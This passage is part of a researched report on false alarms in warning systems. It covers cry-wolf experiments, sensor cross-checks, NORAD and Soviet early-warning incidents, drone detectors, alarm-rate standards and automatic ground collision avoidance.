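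Wickens and Colcombe thought that slower responses partly explained the gain in accuracy, because the longer a pilot waited, the clearer it became whether an aircraft was on a conflicting course. They said they could not fully explain such a large gain. The alert was slightly more accurate in the second experiment, but not by nearly enough to account for it. The two thresholds were also tested on different groups of pilots. The groups had similar experience, but with only 12 pilots in each, some of the difference could be due to chance.

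Spoken alerts did not affect tracking in the first experiment. In the second, where alerts were more frequent, pilots tracked slightly worse with spoken alerts than with coloured ones. This result was also marginal, but interruptions may have begun to affect tracking.

### Air traffic controllers and network analysts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined aircraft tracks and civilian controllers' actions around 495 real-world alerts of possible mid-air conflicts, 45% of which were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that drew no response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there were ignoring true alerts or responding late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

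In a laboratory study, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on other tasks. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who responds to half of all alarms without knowing which are real will ignore about half of the real ones. The controllers seem to have been far more selective, presumably because they could see the aircraft and understand what they were doing.

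The field study included only about 270 true alerts, so it could easily have missed a rare but fatal lapse. Controllers complied less with alerts, and relied more on the system, when a conflict was hard to visualise. They may have avoided the cry-wolf effect mainly because most conflicts were easy to visualise.

Network security is closer to the desk work of an intelligence analyst. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", meaning two logins to the same account from cities too far apart for anyone to travel between them in the time available. They had to pass each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. Nobody told the participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

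The median share of passed-on alarms that were real fell from 80% in the half-false group to 33% in the group with more false alarms. Most of this drop follows from the base rate, since the less reliable system gave people more false alarms to dismiss. The group averages imply that people in the half-false group passed on about 7 of their 25 false alarms (28%), while people in the other group passed on about 10 of their 43 (23%), so the second group was no worse at dismissing them. The share of real alarms that participants caught didn't differ significantly between the groups.

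The group with more false alarms took an average of 21.4 seconds per alarm, compared with 15.6 for the other group. The paper suggests that people in that group had seen too few real attacks to learn what one looks like. Roden (2019) gives another possible reason in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, an earlier thesis on the same experiment. A mistake in handing out access codes put a whole class of 20 students in the group where half the alarms were false. Most of the people who had volunteered outside class, and who generally took longer, ended up in the group with more false alarms. Some of the delay may therefore come from who was in each group rather than from the false alarms.

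The false alarms made no significant difference to how participants rated their workload. Average ratings of mental demand were almost identical in the two groups, and frustration was slightly lower in the group with more false alarms. This is some evidence that false alarms are not always stressful, although the participants were mostly novices working in a calm room, with no other tasks and nothing at stake.

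### Why the results differ

| Study | Share of alarms that were true | Other work | How people could check an alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dixon and colleagues** | 56% | Tracking | Work out a difficult gauge reading | False alarms harmed both tasks |
| **Wickens and Colcombe** | 78%, then 72% | Tracking | Look at aircraft on a small map | The lower threshold improved both tasks |
| **Wickens and colleagues** | 55% | Real air traffic control | Look at aircraft they were already following | No sign of a cry-wolf effect |
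| ***A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*** | 50% or 14% | None | Compare login data with written guidance | More time per alarm, similar detection |

The share of true alarms cannot explain these differences by itself. It was almost the same for the students with the gauge, who did badly, as for the air traffic controllers, who coped well.

A better explanation is how much people could see for themselves. Controllers follow the aircraft continuously, so an alert usually concerns something they already understand, and they can often dismiss a false one at a glance. The students with the gauge had to stop tracking and do mental arithmetic to check an alert. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots were somewhere in between, because the traffic display was close to the tracking task and showed the geometry of a conflict.

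The time spent checking alarms matters more when people have other work. At 21 seconds each, a hundred alarms take about 35 minutes, which a network analyst can probably spare. An operator who is also defending a ship has to take that time from other tasks. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, however, the delay from the cry-wolf effect appeared only when tracking was easy, so a heavier workload did not simply make the effect worse.

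The kind of false alarm may matter too. An alert about two aircraft that pass four miles apart, when the limit is three, is wrong but understandable, and a controller may be glad of it. An alarm about nothing gives people a reason to doubt the system. Many of the false alarms in the intrusion-detection experiment were borderline. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) reports that 21 of them involved journeys whose timing was close to what a real traveller could manage. Others had an innocent explanation, such as a phone that connected through its home country. One participant reported passing on doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

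Even the researchers changed how many alarms they labeled false, from 48 of the 50 in the high-false-alarm group in Roden's thesis to 43 in the later paper. That group caught an average of 98% of the real alarms under the earlier labels, but only 69% under the later ones. Uncertainty about which alarms are false makes any measurement of how well people tell true alarms from false ones uncertain too. The idea that borderline false alarms do less harm than baseless ones is plausible, but none of the four studies compared the two while keeping everything else the same.

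A ship's air-defence team with a clear tactical picture is in some ways like the air traffic controllers, and may tolerate a fair number of false alarms about aircraft it is already watching, at least until too many arrive at once. A helicopter crew has little chance to check a missile warning, so the controllers' good record is little reason to expect the same of the crew. All four studies also used alarms that were true at least 14% of the time. In the 10,000-contact example, under 2% of the combat system's alarms were true, and people might respond very differently to alarms that unreliable.

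## Cutting false alarms through better sensors and data

A false alarm doesn't distract the operator if the system stops it first. Engineers can require confirmation from a second sensor, have the system track a contact for longer before declaring it, train the software on the harmless objects its sensors will detect, and check that the data on the display are genuine. Extra sensors and longer tracking add evidence, so they can remove false alarms while missing fewer real threats than a stricter threshold would.

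### Requiring two sensors to agree

Take two sensors, each with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and raise an alarm only when both detect a threat. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

- hits: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%
- false alarms: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

The rule removes 19 out of 20 false alarms and nearly doubles the misses, from 5% to almost 10%. That is still much better than raising the threshold on one sensor. Under the normal model used earlier, a single sensor with the same 0.25% false alarm rate would catch only about 69% of threats.

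The assumption that the sensors err independently is weak. Two infrared cameras on the same helicopter, for example, may both react to the same burning vehicle. Suppose that one fifth of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that misleads both. With a 5% false alarm rate for each sensor, these shared causes will make both wrong together on 1% of harmless cases. Chance agreement among their other errors raises the joint rate to about 1.2%, which means about 115 false alarms instead of 25 in the earlier example of 10,000 contacts. Even if engineers eliminated every error that the sensors don't share, 100 would remain. Whether different things mislead the second sensor therefore matters more than how good it is.

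Under this rule, a warning also has to wait for the slower sensor. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the order in which American sensors would detect a Soviet attack. Satellites would detect the launches almost at once. Coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and other radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after launch. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves time for a radar to confirm the satellite's detection. A missile from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time, and a helicopter crew has only seconds.

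### Watching a contact over several scans

A single sensor can check its detections by scanning again. Much of the noise that crosses a radar's threshold disappears by the next scan, whereas an aircraft reappears a little further along a plausible path. Tracking software links detections from successive scans, and designers can set it to declare a contact only after, for example, two detections in three scans.

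| Rule for raising an alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Delay after the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One sensor, one scan** | 95% | 5% | None |
| **Two sensors agree, independent errors** | 90% | 0.25% | Until the slower sensor detects the threat |
| **Two sensors agree, one fifth of false alarms shared** | 90% | 1.2% | Until the slower sensor detects the threat |
| **One sensor, two detections in three scans** | 99% | 0.7% | One or two scans |
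| **One sensor, three detections in three scans** | 86% | 0.01% | Two scans |

Requiring two detections in three scans produces more hits and fewer false alarms than a single scan, because three scans provide more information than one. But the last two rows assume that errors in successive scans are independent. Often they are not, because a wind turbine or a flock of birds is still there on the next scan. Tracking is therefore much better at removing intermittent noise than real objects that resemble threats.

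Waiting for an extra radar scan can be dangerous for a ship. If its radar sweeps every four seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes 1.2 kilometres closer during that wait. Civil systems can usually tolerate the delay. *BirdRecorder*, a camera system that shuts down wind turbines when birds of prey approach, tracks objects after classifying them, and *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) reports that this made its shutdown decisions more robust.

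### Cross-checks in American missile warning

The record of these measures is unusually detailed for nuclear early warning, because the US government has declassified many of the documents. In 1979 NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, ran the main American warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The centre sent its results to the Pentagon, a backup command post, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and radars tracked the missile itself, so a natural event that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other.

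A single sensor could still start an alarm. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described a conference call he received at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, when he was a military aide at the White House. One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

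Such readings were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences of duty officers about sensor readings and equipment changes between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents went to the next level, which brought in senior commanders, and none reached the level that would have included the President. Two of the four came from real objects in flight, the rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two came from NORAD's own computers, so more sensors would not have prevented them.

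### Test data on the live display, 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not replicate the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

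The simulated attack looked realistic, so officers could not rely on the display to reveal the error. They recognised it because the sensors also sent data directly to the command posts. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter, attached to a memo by Odom (1979, *NORAD False Alarm*), the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes after the test data appeared. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that at least ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken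 off by the time the alert ended, though the President was not aboard.

Brown told Carter that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The Air Force then moved all software testing out of the mountain. The new test facility, on a separate site, was a working equivalent of the warning system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), puts the facility's cost at $16 million and concludes that this type of false alert should not recur.

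Before the facility opened, however, test data was mistaken for real data twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, during trials of a new radar, the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, a wrongly set switch at a ground station in Australia sent test data as live. No forces reacted to either event. For the second test, NORAD had told every user 72 hours ahead, lit warning lights and kept a voice line open, so everyone knew at once what had happened.

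The Soviet Union had the same problem. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a radar commander who ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official in January 1978 without telling his superiors. The computer showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. A separate test site can keep experimental software off live displays, but it doesn't prevent mistakes when people test or demonstrate equipment that is part of the live network.

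### A faulty component, 1980

On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The count soon reached 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that assembled the messages was randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that on 28 May the same equipment had put 2,020 missiles on SAC's display for six seconds.

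Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that three signs had revealed the error within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure for that level of conference was already under way.

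Technicians quickly added software to catch the error. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the false missiles came back, and the new software failed to identify them immediately. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD switched to its backup computer and then made more thorough changes:

- The line-check messages no longer had any space for a number of missiles.
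- New programs followed each message through its preparation and compared what went out with what had gone in.
- Engineers added parity and cyclic redundancy checks, in which the sender calculates a check value from the message and the receiver recalculates it. If the two values differ, something has corrupted the message.
- NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages, which its staff had previously been unable to see.

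A check value protects a message only after the sender calculates it. If a chip has already turned 000 into 200, the value will match the wrong number, so the comparison with the original input is essential. Changing the line-check format was probably the best of the four measures, as well as the simplest, because a corrupted test message could no longer turn into a count of attacking missiles.

SAC also changed when it alerted its crews. Its duty officer had been required to alert them at any sign of attack. Under the new rule, set out in *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors' own data supported it. Officers already had access to the direct sensor data, but now they would usually check it before sending crews to the aircraft. Checking takes time, and Hart and Goldwater thought the original reaction had been prudent, since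 bombers would have only a few minutes to escape a real attack.

It is less certain how well the repairs worked. According to the National Security Archive, Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect 46-cent chip fail again in tests. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD had addressed the problems behind its false events but that the events had continued.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

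Sunlight reflecting off high clouds set off the Soviet satellite false alarm of 26 September 1983. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a slant so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains that this view should have reduced false alarms from clouds and snow. That night, however, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that maximised the reflected sunlight. The computer reported one launch and, a few minutes later, several more. A military commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

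The crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but they could look at the satellite's picture themselves, and it did not confirm a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, thought a surprise attack was unlikely and did not believe the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and prone to errors, and he reported the alarm as false.

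Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war "somewhat exaggerated", though popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing one. The alarm had apparently already gone up the chain of command automatically, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. A news article in the AI Incident Database reports that the absence of an attack on Soviet ground radars also influenced Petrov. This was weak evidence in the first minutes, because missiles from the United States would still have been below the radars' horizon.

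Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out reflections. The Soviet Union also launched early-warning satellites into geostationary orbit, apparently to get a second view of the missile fields so that at least one satellite would always be free of glare. In this case, two sensors of the same type could check each other because the error came from the angle of the sun.

### Drone detectors and unfamiliar clutter

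Detectors that learn from examples can fail badly on a kind of harmless signal missing from those examples. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) tested a detector that monitors radio signals for a link between a drone and its controller. The researchers trained it on scans with a working link and scans of ordinary background radio. On those two conditions, its balanced accuracy, the average of its hit rate and its correct-rejection rate, was 99.2%. But it also reported a linked drone in 30 of 60 scans taken with the controller on and the drone off, a condition left out of its training.

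A guard might well want to know that someone nearby has switched on a controller, even when there is no aircraft to shoot at. Most earlier studies did not treat a controller without an aircraft as a separate harmless class, so their accuracy figures don't show how often it would cause a false alarm.

*MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC for Low-Altitude Non-Cooperative UAV Surveillance* (2026), a survey of methods that use mobile-phone signals as radar, describes a classifier that told drones from birds with 96–98% accuracy on simulated and measured 5G echoes. If it misclassified birds and drones at the same rate, it would mistake 20 to 40 of every 1,000 birds for drones. *EventRadar* (2026) used a camera that records changes in brightness instead of whole images. On field recordings of drones between 700 metres and 1.5 kilometres away, in varied light and with distracting objects, it found 99.1% of the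 drones and made about one false detection in every ten time windows. Every window contained a drone, though, and the false alarm rate could be higher or lower at a real guard post, where the sky is usually free of drones.

*BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* compares old and new methods more directly, although for detecting birds. A neural network produced far fewer false positives than an older technique that picks out blobs in the image. It also found slightly more of the birds (62.4% against 59.3%), so the improvement did not come from a stricter threshold. The test site was near an airfield, and paragliders raised the false positive rate considerably.

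The usual remedy is to train the detector on local clutter. A unit can run a new detector silently for a few weeks, label the harmless objects that set it off, retrain it and then test it on recordings from different days. The unit must also recheck how well it detects real drones, because a detector that has learned to ignore gulls may also ignore a small drone that flies like a gull. More training data won't solve every case. *UAV-DETR* (2026) reports that its detector still mistook birds for drones when they had a very similar shape and flew close to real drones, especially at low resolution. It also missed small drones against the busy texture of city buildings.

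### Why results from a test range may not hold in combat

A tested false alarm rate is an average over the harmless objects present during the test. For example, a detector might react to 0.5% of the clutter on its test range. At a new base, a tenth of the harmless contacts might be of an unfamiliar kind. If the detector reacts to half of those, as the drone detector did with the controllers, and still to 0.5% of the rest, its overall false alarm rate rises to about 5.5%, eleven times the tested figure.

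Short tests can also miss a problem by chance. If a detector raises no false alarms in 60 harmless cases, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 independent harmless cases without a single false alarm. Thousands of frames of the same empty sky on the same afternoon don't meet this requirement because they aren't independent.

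In combat, an enemy can also deliberately mislead the sensors. A decoy that gives off heat and reflects radar like the real target can cause an infrared sensor and a radar to make the same error, with both reporting a threat that is not there. Jamming adds noise, so the system either raises more false alarms or, with a stricter threshold, misses more real threats.

Requiring sensors to agree also lets an enemy stop all alarms by blinding one of them. Designers can let the system rely on the remaining sensor, but in the two-sensor example with independent errors, the false alarm rate would then rise from 0.25% back to 5%. The crew would get twenty times as many false alarms from the same harmless contacts, probably during an attack.

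## Deciding which alerts to raise, delay or suppress

Better sensors produce fewer false detections, but a warship's systems still detect far more than its crew can attend to, and many correct detections need no response. Software between the sensor and the operator can delay an alert, combine it with others or keep it off the display. Each of these prevents some interruptions but risks hiding something that matters.

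### Six ways to filter an alert

A frigate's combat system might raise an alert whenever an unidentified aircraft comes within 20 kilometres. With a persistence delay of three seconds, the aircraft has to stay inside that distance for three seconds before the alert sounds, so a momentary error in the range measurement doesn't trigger a false alert. Like the earlier rule that required several radar detections, the delay makes true alerts later, but here the system already has a track and is only waiting to raise an alert about it. A delay can also prevent alerts about real but brief events. For example, if the same delay applied to enemy radar signals, a radar that transmitted for two seconds would never cause an alert.

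When an aircraft patrols at almost exactly 20 kilometres, small measurement errors can make it appear to cross the threshold repeatedly, and the alert starts and stops each time. Engineers prevent this with separate on and off thresholds. For example, the alert might start at 20 kilometres and end only when the aircraft is beyond 22. The drawback is that the alert may never clear if the aircraft turns away but loiters at 21 kilometres.

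One event can also set off many alerts. If a generator fails, the radar, its cooling system and several displays may each report a fault, when the crew needs only one message about the generator. The system can merge these alerts, and can also merge those from several sensors that detect the same missile. But it may then combine two missiles flying close together into one alert, and a crew that has dealt with the first may not look for the second. A merged alert should therefore show how many detections it contains and sound again when a new one joins. *MIL-STD-411F*, the U.S. Department of Defense's standard for aircrew alerts, addresses part of this problem. The main warning signal stays on until a crew member cancels it or the problem is over, but its sound stops within ten seconds. Cancelling the signal also resets it so that it can announce something new.

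Some alerts are accurate but pointless because the operator can't act on them. The engineering standards of Los Alamos National Laboratory reserve alarms for conditions that require the operator to act. They classify other useful information as advisories, which generally don't sound a horn or buzzer. As a rule of thumb, a condition that takes more than 30 minutes to become abnormal is also an advisory, because the operator should notice it during ordinary checks. Under these standards, many alerts on the submarine cybersecurity display that Conklin and colleagues describe would not be alarms, because the crew can't fix the faults at sea. Suppressing them entirely could still be a mistake, since a crew that can't repair a faulty sensor may need to know not to rely on it. Suppression can also fail if the system has the wrong information about the ship, for example if a switch left in the "in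 port" position silences alerts at sea.

The remaining alerts need an order of priority. Designers usually base this on how much harm a condition could do and how soon someone has to act, so they consider the same consequences as when setting a threshold. Priority is separate from how certain an alert is, which graded alarms can show. If every engineering team rates its own alerts as urgent, the priority levels soon become useless. Operators can also miss a pattern among lower-priority alerts. Conklin and colleagues give the example of medium-severity alerts that appear slowly in different parts of a submarine's network. Each is easy to ignore, and a busy operator may never connect them.

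Finally, the system can hold minor alerts until the operator is less busy. A notice that a friendly helicopter is running low on fuel can probably wait two minutes during a missile attack, but not twenty. A held alert may become urgent while it waits. If the system releases all held alerts together, the operator also gets a burst of old alerts just after an emergency. A time limit on each held alert and a visible count of those waiting would reduce both risks.

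These filters make it harder to know when to rely on a silent system, because silence can mean either that nothing has crossed the threshold or that the software is withholding an alert. Operators need to know the rules and be able to look up what the system has withheld.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

The oil, chemical and power industries have numerical limits on alarms. The best known come from EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and from ISA-18.2, an American standard for process plants. Engineers usually quote these benchmarks for one operator:

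| Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA benchmark for normal operation | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 or fewer** | Very likely to be acceptable | Very likely to be acceptable |
| **2** | Manageable | About the most an operator can manage on average |
| **5** | Likely to be over-demanding | Above the manageable average |
| **More than 10** | Very likely to be unacceptable | An alarm flood |

Alarm rates in many workplaces far exceed these limits. Conklin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which network security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about 31 every ten minutes. A team would need about 16 analysts on duty at all times to keep each analyst at the ISA maximum. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* (2010) found that operators' actual alarm loads differed from the standards. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational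 awareness by rationalising control room alarms* notes that following the EEMUA recommendations may mean cutting alarms to a tenth of their current number.

The benchmarks are not precise limits on human ability. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* describes an experiment that measured how quickly and accurately people responded to pipeline alarms. Results at 20 alarms in ten minutes differed significantly from those at every other rate, and the study recommended a maximum of one alarm per minute. That is ten times the rate listed as very likely to be acceptable in both sets of benchmarks. An operator may be able to handle one alarm a minute for a while but not for a whole shift. At the highest rate, results also differed significantly between alarms listed by time and alarms grouped by category, and the study recommended grouping them by category. HPOG's *Alarm handling*,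 a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, links better alarm systems to less stress and fewer errors, but this is advice rather than an experimental result.

MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human-engineering standard, concentrates more on how alarms behave. The current edition is revision H, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020). Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), an audit of a design toolkit for space software, reproduces the requirements for information systems. Its rules on notifications give no maximum number of alarms per operator, but the requirements include the following:

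- Sounds supplement visual signals and direct the user to the right display.
- An intermittent signal stops automatically when it no longer applies, or when the user ends it.
- If users can customise alarms, they can check the current settings for critical ones.
- When one person takes over from another, the system provides the status of the alarms.
- Critical information stands out from everything else.
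- Information for operators and information for maintainers go on separate displays, unless a combined display meets the needs of both.

The last requirement is relevant to the submarine display, where a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) can appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer firmware. An older revision of the standard, quoted in the FAA's *Alarms, audio, & voice* (2003), also required an alarm to make users more likely to detect a condition than normal observation would, so an alarm that everyone ignores would fail even if its detector worked well.

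The industrial limits are a reasonable target for a ship on a quiet patrol, when most alarms concern faulty equipment or harmless contacts. They make much less sense during an attack, because a crew can't reduce the number of incoming missiles the way a refinery's engineers can slow down or redesign a plant. If ten missiles arrive in a minute, the system should raise all ten alerts rather than suppress eight to meet a limit, and it should keep everything else off the display during that minute.

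A fixed limit also doesn't account for how long each alert takes to handle. An industrial alarm may need several minutes of diagnosis, but people in the radar experiment described next took about 12 seconds to classify a contact. At that speed, someone with no other work could classify 50 contacts in ten minutes, which is 25 times the ISA maximum.

### Referring the cases where a person can help most

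A system can select the cases most worth a person's time instead of limiting the number of alerts. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) proposes a method in which a computer examines a batch of contacts, labels some as hostile or non-hostile, and refers the rest to an operator. The operator makes the final decision on those without seeing the computer's estimate. The method assumes that people make more mistakes as they receive more contacts.

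For each contact, the computer estimates the probability p that it is hostile. In the experiment, a false alarm cost 8 points and a miss cost 12, so the expected costs were:

- **If the computer decides:** the smaller of 8 × (1 − p) and 12 × p
- **If the person decides:** 8 × (1 − p) × F + 12 × p × (1 − H)

H and F are the person's hit rate and false alarm rate at a given load. The benefit of referring the contact is the first cost minus the second. For each possible load, the computer selects the contacts with the largest benefits and adds up those benefits. It then chooses the load with the highest total.

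Participants classified contacts with a decision tree, a series of questions about speed, altitude and so on. Someone who follows the tree correctly will have a hit rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 4.6%. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model came close to people's actual performance. In the model, a person correctly works through ten contacts in two minutes, and the system labels any others at random. It gives these expected costs:

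| Computer's estimate that the contact is hostile | Computer decides | Person with 10 contacts decides | Person with 15 contacts decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| **5%** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The uncertain contact is worth referring even to an overloaded person. The probably harmless contact is worth referring only at the lighter load, because referring it at the heavier load nearly triples the expected loss.

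Kaza and colleagues tested the method on paid adult volunteers using a simulated radar screen. In the first experiment, 28 people classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts in each two-minute round so that the researchers could estimate H and F at each load. The second experiment, with 15 new participants, compared the referral rule with a policy that always referred seven contacts at random, using the same batches of 30 contacts for both. The rule rarely referred more than nine contacts. It led to a lower total penalty for mistakes, and the difference was far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

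Random referral is a weak comparison, though, because a designer would normally try to send people the difficult cases. In simulations, the rule's costs were at least 15% lower than with random referral, but almost the same as with a policy that always referred a fixed number of the most suitable contacts. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the right contacts rather than from adjusting the load. A fixed number might be better in practice, since Kaza and colleagues note that a changing workload can itself cause stress and fatigue.

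The estimates of human performance may also be too favourable. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 people in the first experiment and 14 in the second. Some of those they excluded may have coped worst with a heavy load.

### Adjusting cyber alerts to a submarine's workload

In that experiment, the operator's load was known because the computer assigned all the work. The submarine technician in Conklin and colleagues' 2026 proposal has many duties besides cybersecurity. The system would estimate the crew's load from data the submarine already records, so nobody would have to wear sensors. Load would count as high if, for example, the submarine was tracking more than 15 contacts, had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour or had detected a torpedo in the water.

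The system would separately estimate cyber exposure, which is how likely the submarine's current outside connections are to lead to a real attack. During a routine communications session, load is low and exposure is high, so the system would lower its threshold for showing alerts to the technician. When the crew is evading a torpedo and the submarine has no outside connection, the system would raise the threshold for low-value alerts.

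An AI tool would analyse each alert and write out its reasoning. The system could then handle the alert automatically and log it, prompt the technician to check the riskiest step in the reasoning, or flag the alert for a full review. It could also send the case to experts on shore when the submarine could communicate.

The display could become quieter just when an intrusion would do the most damage. To guard against this, Conklin and colleagues would let load affect only low-value alerts, and high exposure would still lower the threshold. They would also keep every automatically handled alert for later audit and occasionally require a human review, so that the technician doesn't get used to approving everything.

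An attacker might also try to manipulate the estimate of the operator's load. Partly for this reason, the proposal excludes the rate of display changes and the volume of non-cyber alerts. Yet its system description lists alert volume as an input. If that includes cyber alerts, an attacker could trigger many minor ones to make the operator seem busy and raise the threshold. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the system on a crew, and they say the rules still need to be calibrated against recorded data and human performance.

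### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) waits until a crash is almost unavoidable, then takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a disoriented, overloaded or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force estimates that such accidents cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and 26% of F-16 losses.

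The system combines the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain heights. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, given its current speed, bank and dive angle, and compares that path with the ground ahead. The recovery is a roll to wings level, then a pull-up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity). The system does nothing as long as the aircraft could still recover later.

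Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the recovery begins when the "time available to avoid ground impact" falls to 1.5 seconds. This is roughly the time left before it is too late to recover, not the time until impact. For example, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second needs about 210 metres of height for a 5-G pull-up. At 1.5 seconds from impact, it would be only about 190 metres up, which is too low. To start 1.5 seconds before the last possible pull-up, it must begin the recovery at about 400 metres, or higher if it has to roll first.

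The late trigger makes it easier to tell which pilots need help. A fighter pilot diving towards a hillside usually intends to pull up, but ten seconds before the last chance to recover, the aircraft's path may look the same as if the pilot were unconscious. By the last moment, a pilot who is in control will normally have started to pull up. Waiting therefore lets the system avoid more needless recoveries without missing more real emergencies. A warning would have to come earlier to give the pilot time to react, and it would not help an unconscious pilot.

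The designers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The first means the system must not endanger a safe aircraft, for instance by acting on bad data. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override it. To meet the second, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain and rate how anxious they felt with different amounts of time available, then used these ratings to set the 1.5-second limit.

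Koltai and colleagues define a nuisance activation as a recovery that starts before the pilot considers it necessary. This could be worse than an unwanted warning because it takes control of the aircraft during a mission. Pilots told them that Auto-GCAS did not activate sooner than they would have acted themselves. Preventing collisions was the designers' third priority, so they had to accept that the system would not prevent every crash. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds that had happened before.

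The same approach would be much harder to use in air defence. The ground does not move, and a needless pull-up usually does little lasting harm. A system that fired at an aircraft at the last moment would face an unpredictable target, and its mistakes could kill people.

The main tests ended in autumn 2010. According to the U.S. Air Force, they included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the failure rate was probably below about 0.2%. That failure rate doesn't show how often the system would activate needlessly on ordinary missions.

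#### Pilots' resistance and trust

Development began in 1983 or earlier, but the Air Force did not put the system into service until 2014. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, report "fierce resistance" from pilots and present the delay as an example of distrust leading to deaths. They say the developers built trust by surveying and interviewing pilots, making the system's operation visible and improving the design in stages.

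The interviews by Koltai and colleagues suggest that distrust was only part of the reason for the delay. Combat equipment often got funding ahead of safety equipment. Some people in the Air Force also believed that good pilots didn't crash into the ground and so didn't need the system. There were rumours that it didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Supporters eventually promoted it as improving combat ability as well as safety. According to an analysis described by the Air Force, every dollar spent on the system would save an estimated $65 in aircraft.

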